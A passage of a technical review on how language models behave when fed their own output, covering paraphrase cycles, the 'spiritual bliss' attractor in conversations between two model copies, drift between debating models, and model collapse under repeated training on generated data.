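The cycle has two steps partly because of the task. A paraphrase has to differ from its source, which rules out a fixed point. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, and a model that tends to produce A's wording is likely to return to it. When Wang and colleagues also gave the model the previous version and required the new text to differ from both versions, the cycle grew to three steps. Translating a text into another language and back also produced a two-step pattern, with a τ of 0.87.

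The cycles persisted when the researchers switched between prompts or between four models. They also persisted at higher temperatures, until the output became nonsense. When the researchers edited 5% of the text after every step, replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. Choosing one of the ten candidates at random, instead of the most probable, weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning.

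Geng and colleagues got a different result with ordinary sampling. They started rewriting chains from 450 opening sentences of books, film scripts and news articles. Under greedy decoding, most chains soon reached a fixed point or a short cycle. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". With sampling, the chains produced many more distinct sentences.

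They ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps at a temperature of 0.7 to see whether the sampled chains would settle later. Except in the last row, the table gives averages over 150 chains for each source.

| | Film scripts | Books | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sentences after 50 steps | 24 | 24 | 31 |
| Different sentences after 500 steps | 104 | 106 | 163 |
| Chains still producing a new sentence in steps 451 to 500 | 67% | 66% | 76% |

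New sentences became rarer, averaging 9 to 15 per 50 steps after the first 50. Most chains had a core of about ten sentences that recurred, but only 5% to 11% of the chains were down to three or fewer sentences by the last 50 steps.

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from their methods. Keeping the most probable of ten candidates brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues also measured how similar two texts were, whereas Geng and colleagues counted a sentence as new if a single character differed. A chain can alternate between two kinds of wording while producing sentences that are all new by Geng and colleagues' measure.

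Rewriting can also increase diversity. Geng and colleagues describe this with entropy, which measures how evenly a set of texts is spread over the possibilities:

H(X) = −Σₛ X(s) log X(s)

X(s) is the share of texts that are identical to s. If 1,000 people ask a model to rephrase the same sentence, the entropy of X starts at zero and sampling can only raise it. Entropy falls if they instead start with 1,000 different wordings of one idea and the model turns most of them into the same few sentences.

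Entropy cannot fall if, for every text, the probabilities of arriving at it from all texts add up to 100%. The five-version chain does not meet this condition. The probabilities add up to 180% for C and only 20% for A, so the texts can become concentrated at C. Language models also favour some wordings, so whether entropy rises or falls depends on where the texts start.

Diversity within a chain was higher with sampling and when the researchers alternated prompts. Longer starting sentences also tended to produce more versions, with a correlation of 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini on sentences from books but only 0.23 on film scripts. When the model rewrote whole paragraphs, it rarely repeated one exactly, although individual sentences often came back. These counts measure differences in wording, and a chain with many different sentences may simply be losing the original meaning.

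Training data may influence where a chain ends up. In *Anchored or Drifting*, Łapacz and Pawlak (2026) had language models continue a passage past the point where only their own text remained in the context. The output moved away from the starting passage more slowly when that passage came from the training data. In small image models, training images barely changed, while over 90% of unseen images ended up closer to the training images than they had started. The researchers did not measure whether language models' output also moved towards training examples.

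### Two copies of one model

Two copies of a model can talk to each other without a person adding anything. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes conversations between two copies that were told, for example, that they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. Their messages then became more grateful and spiritual. By turn 30, most conversations had turned to themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji or empty messages. Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

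Anthropic called this end point the "spiritual bliss" attractor and had not trained the model to produce it. The 90% to 100% figure, which is often misread, is the share of conversations that turned to consciousness. For the later spiritual themes, the card gives only the word "most".

The state also appeared outside free conversation. In automated safety tests, which gave the model a task or role, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. But when the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. The full progression therefore depends partly on the researchers not letting the copies stop.

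These transcripts alone do not show that the model experiences anything, because a model trained on human spiritual writing could produce such text with or without experience. Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. Claude Opus 4 described the conversations as joyful when it read them, but Eleos AI Research, which interviewed the model for the same card, found that simple prompt changes could make it claim to be a person or deny being conscious.

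Later models end their conversations differently. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models, sorted by how they ended.

| Model | End state | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
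| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared in models from the 4.5 series onwards. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Some conversations began with a small task that the copies had invented, but this structure faded within a few turns.

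*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) did find spiritual bliss in a 4.5 model. The researchers ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the state in the first half of the conversation, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

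The two results for Sonnet 4.5 may differ because the two groups used different definitions. Lopez-Sola and colleagues counted both spiritual language and a final phase of "symbolic compression", while Anthropic put emoji exchanges in a separate category. The prompts also differed, and five conversations per model is a small sample.

### How different models influence each other

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, studied 20-turn debates on controversial topics, using models from six developers. Each debate was between two copies of one model or two different models. The researchers converted each message into a vector of 384 numbers representing its meaning and style, then subtracted the average vector for the topic.

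When a model debated a copy of itself, its messages were similar to those of other models at first, then became more distinctive to that model. The same thing happened when the speakers had no side to defend, and repeated runs ended with similar messages.

Ko and Geiping also calculated how well separated these regions are by dividing the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points. All the scores were above one, which they took as evidence of separate regions. The repeated runs are better evidence, because this score can't fall below one even when the regions overlap. The distance between two groups of points always includes the spread within each, so two groups with equal spread would score 2 even if they overlapped completely. Four of the eight models scored less than 2.

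Differences in style also support the finding. An AI judge rated the messages from 0 to 1 for traits such as agreement and flattery. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, compared with 0.12 for Qwen 3.5. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 0.84 for agreement, while Grok 4.1 scored 0.12.

When two different models debated, they usually moved towards each other. On average, their end points were 24% closer together than when each model talked to itself. To see which model had moved more, Ko and Geiping calculated

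α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

Here s_A and s_B are the points where models A and B end up when each talks to a copy of itself, and m is where A ends up when it talks to B. An α of 0 means A did not move towards B's usual end point, and 1 means it moved the whole distance in that direction. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation, so Haiku's influence is visible in the text as well as in the vectors.

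Some of this apparent movement would occur without any influence, because a model's end point varies from one conversation to the next. In 384 dimensions, a single end point usually lies away from the model's average. A new run will tend to land nearer the average, and the formula counts part of that shift as movement towards the partner. The values of α are therefore probably too high, and a model whose end points vary more will look easier to influence. Comparing these values with those from repeated conversations between copies of the same model would show how much of the movement is due to chance.

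### Why conversations drift

The writer Scott Alexander suggested in 2025 that spiritual bliss comes from a small bias that grows at each turn. Ko and Geiping summarise this as each copy of the model returning a slightly stronger version of its partner's positive tendencies. Other writers suggest that the cause is the assistant character that models learn in post-training. Developers specify this character incompletely, and without a user to help, the model may default to whatever behaviour training reinforced most. Lopez-Sola and colleagues instead attribute the state to the dynamics of dialogue, because models from four developers reached it from different starting points.

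These explanations can be partly true at the same time. Let x be the strength of a trait, such as spiritual language, in one message. Suppose the reply keeps a proportion g of it and adds a fixed amount b from the model's own character:

x(t+1) = g · x(t) + b

If g is below 1, the trait settles at b/(1 − g), whatever its starting level. With b at 0.5, the trait settles at 1 when g is 0.5, and at 5 when g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the trait keeps growing until something else limits it. A small bias (b) can therefore have a large effect, but only if the speakers mostly echo each other (g is close to 1 or above). The assistant character determines b, and agreeable dialogue raises g.

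The changes between Claude models favour the character explanation, because Anthropic used the same kind of conversation for each model and the end states differed. However, new training may also have changed how readily the models agree, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of character. Spiritual bliss appeared in models from four developers, which is some evidence for a general effect of dialogue, but models share training data and methods and may have similar characters. Three of the seven models also mostly did not enter the state under the same conditions.

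Ko and Geiping's results are evidence against unlimited amplification, at least for opinions. When copies of one model discussed a topic without assigned sides, their opinions settled at a level typical of the model instead of becoming ever more extreme. This is consistent with a g below 1. Praise and spiritual language may behave differently, though, because it is easier to return a compliment than to come up with a stronger argument.

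Changing one part of the conversation at a time would separate the explanations better. Researchers could estimate g by making a single message more or less spiritual and measuring how much of the difference remains in the next reply. To test the model's character, they could replace one copy with a script of neutral replies. If the model still turned to consciousness and gratitude, its partner's enthusiasm could not be the cause. They could also instruct one copy to disagree and ask for specific examples. If agreement drives the drift, the drift should then weaken, even though the other copy's character is the same.

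A further test would give Claude Mythos Preview the last few messages of a spiritual conversation between copies of Claude Opus 4. If Mythos Preview returned to its usual circular goodbyes, its character would have influenced its output more than the text did. If it continued with spirals and blessings, the text would have been enough to sustain that state in a model that rarely reaches it by itself.

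## Model collapse under repeated training on generated data

Models retrained for several rounds on generated data alone lose rare content and later become worse in general. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues named this model collapse in a 2023 preprint, which became the *Nature* article *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses information about the tail (the rare part of the distribution), from late collapse, in which its output has little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

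### Three sources of error

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error, which can add up over rounds of training. One arises because samples are finite, so the generated data may by chance lack a rare item that the model could have produced. This error disappears as the sample size approaches infinity.

Another error comes from limited capacity, when a model cannot represent the source even with unlimited data. Suppose half the numbers in a dataset cluster around −2 and half around 2, each cluster with a standard deviation of 1, and the model can only represent a single bell curve. The best fit puts 35% of its output between −1 and 1, compared with 16% of the original data. Limited capacity alone adds no further error in later rounds, because the data then come from a single bell curve, which the model can represent exactly.

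The remaining error comes from imperfect learning, when training does not find the best weights or optimizes a slightly wrong objective. These errors can be in the same direction every round. Over 100 rounds, random errors of equal size partly cancel and typically add up to ten times a single error, while errors of that size in the same direction add up to 100 times a single error.

How developers sample text from the model can also add bias. Suppose a model learns perfectly from unlimited data but always generates text at a temperature of 0.9. Ten rounds of generating and retraining have the same effect as sampling once from the original model at a temperature of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Three words with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% end up at about 97%, 3% and 0.4%.

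### How a rare word disappears

Suppose a word makes up 1% of a source, and someone draws 100 words from it at random. Each draw misses the word 99% of the time, so the chance that the sample doesn't contain it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it is missing, a model that copies the proportions in the sample gives the word a probability of zero. The model will never write the word, so no later sample can contain it.

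A neural network never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, so a lost word may reappear, but the lost information does not return with it. In a closed loop, each model learns about the source only from the previous model's sample. If that sample no longer indicates that a treaty dates from 1846, a later model may still write 1846, but nothing in its data makes that year more likely than 1848. The right year has to come from outside the loop, for example from human-written text or from weights trained on the original data.

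The effect on overall diversity is easy to calculate. Let D be the chance that two words drawn at random from a model are different:

D = 1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

Each draw from the next model amounts to picking one of the M words in the sample. With probability 1/M, both draws pick the same word in the sample, so they cannot differ. Otherwise they pick two separate words, which the previous model drew independently and which therefore differ with probability D(k). On average, then,

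D(k+1) = (1 − 1/M) · D(k)

With n words per round, diversity falls by a fraction 1/n each round, so with 100 words it falls by 1% per round and halves in about 69 rounds. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves this formula for a simplified next-token predictor. The same formula describes genetic drift, in which a small population loses gene variants because some individuals happen to leave no offspring.

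Rare words disappear much faster than this average suggests. After one round diversity has fallen by only 1%, but the word that made up 1% of the source is already missing in 37% of cases. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how long a word survives. If it appears λ times in a large original dataset, the chance that it is still present after k rounds is about

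1 − exp(−λ · g(k)), where g(1) = 1 and g(k+1) = 1 − exp(−g(k))

The formula gives these chances that the word has disappeared:

| Occurrences in the original data | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | Practically zero | Practically zero | 14% |

Except for the rarest words, a word has a 50% chance of disappearing within about three rounds for each time it appears in the original data. For a word that appears 1,000 times, that is around 2,900 rounds.

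If the loop continues long enough, only one word remains. The chance that a particular word is the one that remains equals its original probability, because a word's average share over many runs never changes, as in Pólya's urn. Unlike the urn, the closed loop discards the old sample each round, so any word missing from the new sample is lost permanently.

Reaching this end point takes a long time when samples are large. Seddik and colleagues prove that the average time is roughly between M and M² rounds, and their simulations were closer to M. An argument from genetics gives a more exact figure. Every word in a sample is a copy of a word in the previous one, and all M words trace back to a single original word after about 2M rounds on average. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, instead give a time proportional to M times the entropy of the source. That can't hold for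 very varied data, because it would exceed the limit of about 2M. But they are still right that, with the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text they cite, sampling error alone would not reduce a model to a single output in any realistic number of rounds.

The total number of tokens can be a misleading guide to M, because Seddik and colleagues' formula applies separately to each context. If "the treaty was signed in" appears five times in the training data, M is 5 for the word that follows, and the expected diversity of that word falls by 20% per round. The effect is weaker in real networks because they also learn from similar contexts, whereas the simplified predictor treats all contexts as unrelated.

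### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Similar losses occur with continuous quantities, such as the brightness of a pixel. Suppose someone fits a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² to M numbers, draws M new numbers from it, fits a new curve to those, and so on. From one round to the next, the curve changes as follows:

μ(k+1) = μ(k) + z · σ(k)/√M

σ²(k+1) = σ²(k) · χ²/(M − 1)

Here z is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and χ² is the sum of the squares of M − 1 such numbers. The mean takes a random walk because each sample's average differs from the current mean by a random amount. The average of χ² is M − 1, so the expected variance stays the same from round to round.

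The variance still shrinks in nearly every run, because its changes multiply. If it rises by 50% in one round and falls by 50% in the next, it ends at 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of where it started. More precisely, the logarithm of the random factor averages about −1/(M − 1), so the typical variance after k rounds is

σ²(k) ≈ σ²(0) · e^(−k/(M−1))

With M = 100 numbers per round, the variance in a typical run falls to 36% of its starting value after 100 rounds and below 0.01% after 1,000. Suresh and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1, and that the number of rounds this takes grows roughly in proportion to M. The average variance over all runs stays constant only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them.

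Averaged over many runs, the squared distance between the mean and its original value is kσ²(0)/M, which grows without limit as k increases. In any one run, however, the steps shrink along with σ, so the mean settles somewhere. For large M, half of the runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the starting point, and 18% end more than two standard deviations away. Larger samples slow the process but do not change these proportions.

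Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero while the expected distance between the fitted curve and the source grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows this way because the mean wanders, and that the loss of variance can add only a limited amount. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) raises another objection to using the expected distance, which is that developers train one series of models, not thousands, so they need to know how likely a single series is to end up far from the source.

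Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, also model the common practice of favouring typical outputs. They draw each sample from a curve with variance λσ², which for a bell curve is the same as sampling at temperature λ. At λ = 0.7, the variance falls to about 17% of its original value in five rounds, even with unlimited samples. The mean stops drifting sooner, so the outputs stay closer to the original centre but become more alike.

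### Experiments with text and images

Shumailov and colleagues tested for collapse in OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, small even at the time. They first fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the collection into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and fine-tuned the next model on the continuations. Their published examples run from model 0, the first, to model 9.

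Over repeated rounds of fine-tuning OPT-125m on generated text, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28 when none of the original data was kept. It rose only slightly when a random 10% of the original data was mixed into each round. Before fine-tuning on WikiText-2, OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115, so even the models trained on generated text had learned much of the task.

The samples look worse than these figures suggest. Given a passage about medieval church towers, model 0 continued with a somewhat confused paragraph on architecture, while model 9 listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. This resembles the loops that occur within a single answer, and once such loops are in the training data, the next model learns to write them. To test whether repetition caused the collapse, the researchers penalised repeated text, and perplexity doubled compared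 with the original setup. Repetition is therefore probably not the only cause, but the penalty also made the models' text less natural.

Two features of this experiment would slow the loss of information compared with the theory's closed loop. The prompts were always real Wikipedia text, and each round of fine-tuning began from a model already trained on real text. The researchers also used beam search, which would speed the loss. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and returns the most probable one, so it narrows the output much as a low temperature does. The rise from 20 to 28 therefore reflects these choices as well as sampling error.

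Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models from scratch in every round, including StyleGAN2 on photographs of faces and a diffusion model on handwritten digits. They measured quality by how many generated images resembled real ones, and diversity by how much of the variety in real images the generated ones covered. When each model trained only on its predecessor's unbiased samples, quality and diversity both declined. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the faces grew stronger each round, and the digits were illegible by the tenth.

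When the researchers favoured typical images, quality held up or improved, but diversity fell faster. Someone looking at the images one at a time might not have noticed the problem. Adding real images slowed or stopped the decline, depending on how many were added and whether they were new in each round.

Seddik and colleagues designed a test to isolate sampling error. They trained a small character-level transformer on Shakespeare and treated it as the original source. All later models had the same design, so each could in principle represent the source exactly. The later models' predictions still moved further from the first model's in every round when the training data was all generated, but stayed close when it included real text. Imperfect learning may also have contributed, since training may not find the same weights even when the designs are identical.

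### Losses that average scores miss

Perplexity is a poor measure of whether a model has lost rare content. Suppose a word makes up one in a million tokens, and the probability a model gives it falls from one in a million to one in a trillion. The model will almost never produce the word, but its perplexity on ordinary text rises by only about 0.001%.

Zhang (2026), in *Silent Collapse*, tracked a second quantity, the entropy of the model's predictions on a fixed set of examples, which falls as the predictions become more certain. These are results for GPT-2, trained repeatedly on its own output after starting on WikiText-2:

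| Round | Entropy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.48 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 3.07 | 25.7 |
| 2 | 2.64 | 23.0 |
| 3 | 2.12 | 25.2 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50.1 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 102.5 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 208.0 |

Perplexity improved for two rounds while entropy fell by about a quarter, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have seen progress. In five runs with a smaller model on simple children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at round 4 in the median run, and perplexity passed five times its lowest value at round 6.

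The two-round warning depends on where Zhang set these thresholds. In the GPT-2 run, entropy did not fall below half until round 4, when perplexity had already doubled from its lowest point. A steady decline in entropy is a better warning sign than its crossing a fixed threshold.

Zhang also tested how easily models recover. After brief training on a small amount of real text, the round 2 model reached a perplexity of 64, the round 4 model reached 57, and the round 8 model recovered only to 124. Models from late rounds were clearly harder to repair, but the round 4 model did slightly better than the round 2 model, so recovery did not get harder before perplexity rose. With more real text and longer training, all three recovered to about 40.

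A model can also keep writing fluently while its factual accuracy declines. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, call this knowledge collapse. They repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on text that was 25%, 50% or 100% model-generated. After each round, they asked it 100 questions in each of five school subjects.

Accuracy fell in all three cases, and it fell sooner when more of the training text was generated. For a time, the models gave wrong answers in the right format and with high confidence. One question asked what two groups in ancient India had both opposed. The model trained on half generated text gave the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, in rounds 1, 2 and 4. By round 11 it gave a wrong answer, legalistic asceticism, with a probability of 98%. The model trained only on generated text was writing gibberish by that round.

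Accuracy also depended on the prompt. On US history questions, when half the training text was generated, accuracy lasted longest with prompts for a short answer. With prompts that included worked examples, it collapsed by round 6. Some of the measured loss therefore occurred because the model became less able to follow prompts, and it may still have held facts that it failed to give.

The decline was slower when the researchers trained the model only on passages related to world religions. Its accuracy in that subject fell by about 0.05 percentage points per round, compared with 0.84 for general text. The experiment used only one small model, and a score on 100 questions has a standard error of up to five points. At least 25% of the training text was always generated, so the experiment does not show how much accuracy the model would lose from repeated fine-tuning alone. *Epistemic diversity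 across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) uses "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean a continuing narrowing of ideas in society.

Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) found in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* that counting rare items can also hide a loss. In their experiment with small pictures of clothing, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated images as bags after six rounds, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The researchers had added noise to some generated images before each round of training, which made bags less typical and moved other items across the classifier's boundary, so that they counted as bags.

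They also developed a way to predict such losses without running the whole loop. Given the probability that a model produces a rare item, standard formulas give the chance of each possible number of rare items in the next training set. They then trained many models for one round each, on datasets with different numbers of rare items, and measured how often each model produced such items. Combining the two steps gives a forecast for six rounds.

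The method forecast the risk that typical rare items would fall below half their original share. On simple two-dimensional data, its forecasts differed from the observed risk by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points for nine of ten kinds of model. The error was 16.4 points for the tenth, because that model's response to the same kind of data changed from round to round. The method has not yet been tested on a language model, whose rare content is much harder to list and count.

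### Random draws that repeat

The theory assumes that every round uses fresh random draws, but software does not always provide them. Programs produce random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed gives the same numbers. Researchers often fix the seed so that others can reproduce their results.

In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) found that repeated training on generated data can cause a rapid collapse that has little to do with ordinary sampling error. They used vLLM, a popular program for running language models. At each step, it draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability to q. If a batch of prompts shares one seed, every text in the batch gets the same values of q at the same step.

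Suppose a token draws a q of 0.01. Where the model gives that token a probability of 5%, the sampler picks it about 83% of the time on average, and this happens across many unrelated texts. Training on those texts raises the token's probability. If the next round uses the same seed, the token gets the same low q, the sampler picks it even more often, and its probability rises again, so a random error becomes a constant bias.

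Liu and Han separated the two conditions by changing the seeds in four ways. They measured diversity as the share of four-word sequences that were unique. This share was at least 0.98 at the start, and the table gives its value after three rounds.

| Seeds | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole batch, the same in every round | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| One for the whole batch, new in every round | 0.96 | 0.98 |
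| One for each prompt, the same in every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One for each prompt, new in every round | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Diversity collapsed only when the texts shared the same random draws and every round reused those draws. When the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B wrote with separate seeds, most of its diversity returned, but 46% of its texts still opened with the favoured phrase, because training had built that preference into the weights.

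Models can still degrade when the seeds are fixed. Liu and Han studied eight models without repeated draws. Five drifted slowly, as the theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three rounds. Those three still had high diversity scores because incoherent text contains many unique word sequences.

Liu and Han also examined data from an earlier collapse experiment with Gemma-2-27B and found as much duplication as a shared seed would produce. Other reports of fast collapse may have the same flaw. A shared seed is unlikely to explain the jackrabbit text, because standard beam search does not choose tokens randomly.

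### Eight definitions of collapse

Researchers disagree about whether a given result is model collapse, partly because they use the term for different things. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions, some of them implicit. Several of the definitions depend on population risk, which is the model's expected error on real data. For language models, perplexity measures this error. The table applies the eight definitions to the OPT-125m experiment.

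| What counts as collapse | Did it happen to OPT-125m? |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in error | Unclear, since papers often set no threshold |
| Any rise in error compared with training on real data | Yes |
| Error that grows without limit over the rounds | No, it levelled off |
| Variety that shrinks towards zero | Not in the rounds tested |
| A change in how much additional data improves the model | Not tested |
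| Whole kinds of content that disappear or blend together | No, according to Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Rare content that disappears | Disputed |
| New content that the original source would not produce | Yes |

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the experiment does not show a loss of rare content. Shumailov and colleagues found that later models wrote more text to which the first model assigned high probability, as would be expected if rare content were lost. They also found that later models wrote some text that the first model would almost never have produced. An overall count of improbable text cannot show whether rare content was lost, because new errors can replace lost facts in the count. Researchers would have to check whether particular rare facts and phrases from the original data survived.

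Researchers have also drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they defined collapse differently. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, a standard measure of error in generated faces doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They counted the increase as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who used the term only for error that grows without limit, took the graph as evidence that collapse had not occurred.

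Both sides read the graph correctly, but their definitions are useful for different practical questions. A company deciding whether to train on generated images cares if the error doubles, even if it then stops growing. Someone who fears that AI models will eventually become useless needs to know whether the error keeps growing.

The definitions also lead to different forecasts. Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in error under realistic conditions, where generated text accumulates alongside human text. They expect some loss of rare content but can't say how much. They suggest that researchers report each effect separately instead of giving a single verdict. *Context Collapse* (2026) repeats their list of definitions, but none is generally accepted.

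### Mode collapse and preference training

Mode collapse is an older term for a failure within a single round of training. A mode is a common type of example in the data, such as the digit 7 in a set of handwritten digits. An image model has mode collapse if it trains on all ten digits but never produces a 7. This can happen even when all the training data is human-made. If developers then train a new model only on the first model's images, the new model has no 7s to learn from. Some researchers also use the term for modes that disappear over several rounds, so it overlaps with one of the eight definitions of model collapse.

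Preference training narrows a model's output for yet another reason. In this stage of post-training, developers reward answers that people prefer, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model. For a reward r(y) and a penalty of strength β, the ideal result is

p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. The most likely answer receives a reward of 1, the others receive 0, and β is 0.5. The formula multiplies the first answer's weight by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 95%. The model's answers become much less varied after one stage of training, even though none were lost through sampling. The other two answers remain possible, and the ratio between their probabilities is still 2 to 1.

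Larger samples in each round slow the loss of rare words through sampling but don't correct a preference for one answer, so sample size helps to tell the two effects apart. Schaeffer and colleagues regard the low variety of current models' outputs as an existing problem that deserves more attention than predictions of catastrophic collapse.

The two effects can also combine. If developers train a successor on the narrowed model's answers, the successor learns the 95% as though it were a fact about the source. A second round of preference training with the same reward then raises that figure to over 99%.

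## How much real data prevents collapse

When developers train models on generated data over several rounds, keeping the original real data is usually enough to stop the error from growing without limit. Real data comes from the source the model is supposed to learn, such as human-written text. To keep improving, the model also needs new information from outside the loop, and how fast it improves depends on how much of the new data is real.

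Suppose a developer starts with a million human-written documents, and every model in turn writes a million more. The tenth model could then train on three different datasets:

| Workflow | Training data for the tenth model | Human-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | The million documents by the ninth model | 0% |
| Accumulate | All ten million documents | 10% |
| Accumulate and subsample | A million documents drawn at random from the ten million | About 10% |

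### Why keeping old data limits the error

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that accumulation limits the error in linear regression. A linear regression model predicts a number by multiplying each of d inputs by a weight and adding up the results. The real data follow true weights w*, plus random noise with variance σ². The first model fits M real examples and gets the weights w* + e₁, where e₁ is an error caused by the noise. In every later round, the latest model supplies new answers for the same M examples, with new noise of the same variance.

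Under replacement, each model learns its predecessor's weights plus a new error:

w(k) = w* + e₁ + e₂ + … + e_k

The errors are independent, so their average squares add up. After ten rounds, the squared error is ten times that of the first model.

Under accumulation, fitting all k batches together gives the average of k separate fits, because every batch has the same inputs. The first k − 1 fits average to the previous model's weights, w(k−1). The newest batch alone would give w(k−1) + e_k, but it makes up only 1/k of the data, so

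w(k) = w(k−1) + e_k/k

Dividing an error by k divides its square by k². The average squared errors are therefore

Replace: σ²d/(M − d − 1) · k

Accumulate: σ²d/(M − d − 1) · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64). The table gives each error as a multiple of the first model's error. In the table's last column, developers discard the old data but generate k times as much new data in round k.

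| Round | Replace | Accumulate | Replace with ever larger datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 | 5.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.64 | 7.5 |

Larger synthetic datasets slow the growth, but the last column follows the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. So accumulation works because it keeps the old data, not only because it makes the dataset bigger.

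If a model copies the word proportions in its training data, repeatedly adding its outputs to that data works like Pólya's urn with the balls added in batches. A word in the original data never leaves the pool, but its share may settle above or below its true value.

### Tests on trained models

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small transformers, with 9 to 125 million weights, on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so "real" data here means only data from outside the loop. Each round started with an untrained model. Replacing the earlier data raised the error on unseen stories at every model size, while accumulating data kept it level or lowered it. As in the regression, replacing the data with ever larger synthetic datasets slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

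Accumulation also kept the error roughly level in a model of molecular shapes, but in an image model trained on faces, the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. Even when accumulation prevents a large rise in average error, a model can lose some of the rarer features of its training data.

Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the comparison in three settings that Shumailov and colleagues had used to demonstrate collapse. One was the bell curve refitted to its own samples. If data accumulate, with M numbers per round, the average variance settles at this fraction of its original value:

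sin(π/√M) / (π/√M)

With M = 100, that is 98.4%, whereas under replacement the variance shrinks towards zero.

Another setting was kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability around every data point. The error grew quickly when generated data replaced the earlier data. Accumulating the data instead sometimes reduced the error, because generated points filled gaps between the real ones. If the bump widths were badly chosen, the error could still grow without limit under accumulation, though very slowly.

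Kazdan and colleagues also fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on about 12,500 examples from an Nvidia dataset for following instructions. The models got worse under replacement but not under accumulation.

Training on all the accumulated data takes more computation every round, so they also tested subsampling, where each model trains on only part of the accumulated pool. In these three settings and two others, the error was higher than with full accumulation and lower than with replacement, and it usually levelled off. Training on part of the pool adds sampling error, which affects the data the model generates. But each round's new data are a smaller share of the pool than the last round's, so the pool changes less and less. When the task is to estimate an average from large samples, the squared error levels off at about 2.9 times its first value, compared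 with 1.64 times for full accumulation.

In a separate experiment, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B once on each of many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Both the number of real examples and their share affected the result. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding about 1,024 synthetic ones helped. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always made the model worse. In some cases, removing all the synthetic examples improved the model more than doubling the number of real ones did.

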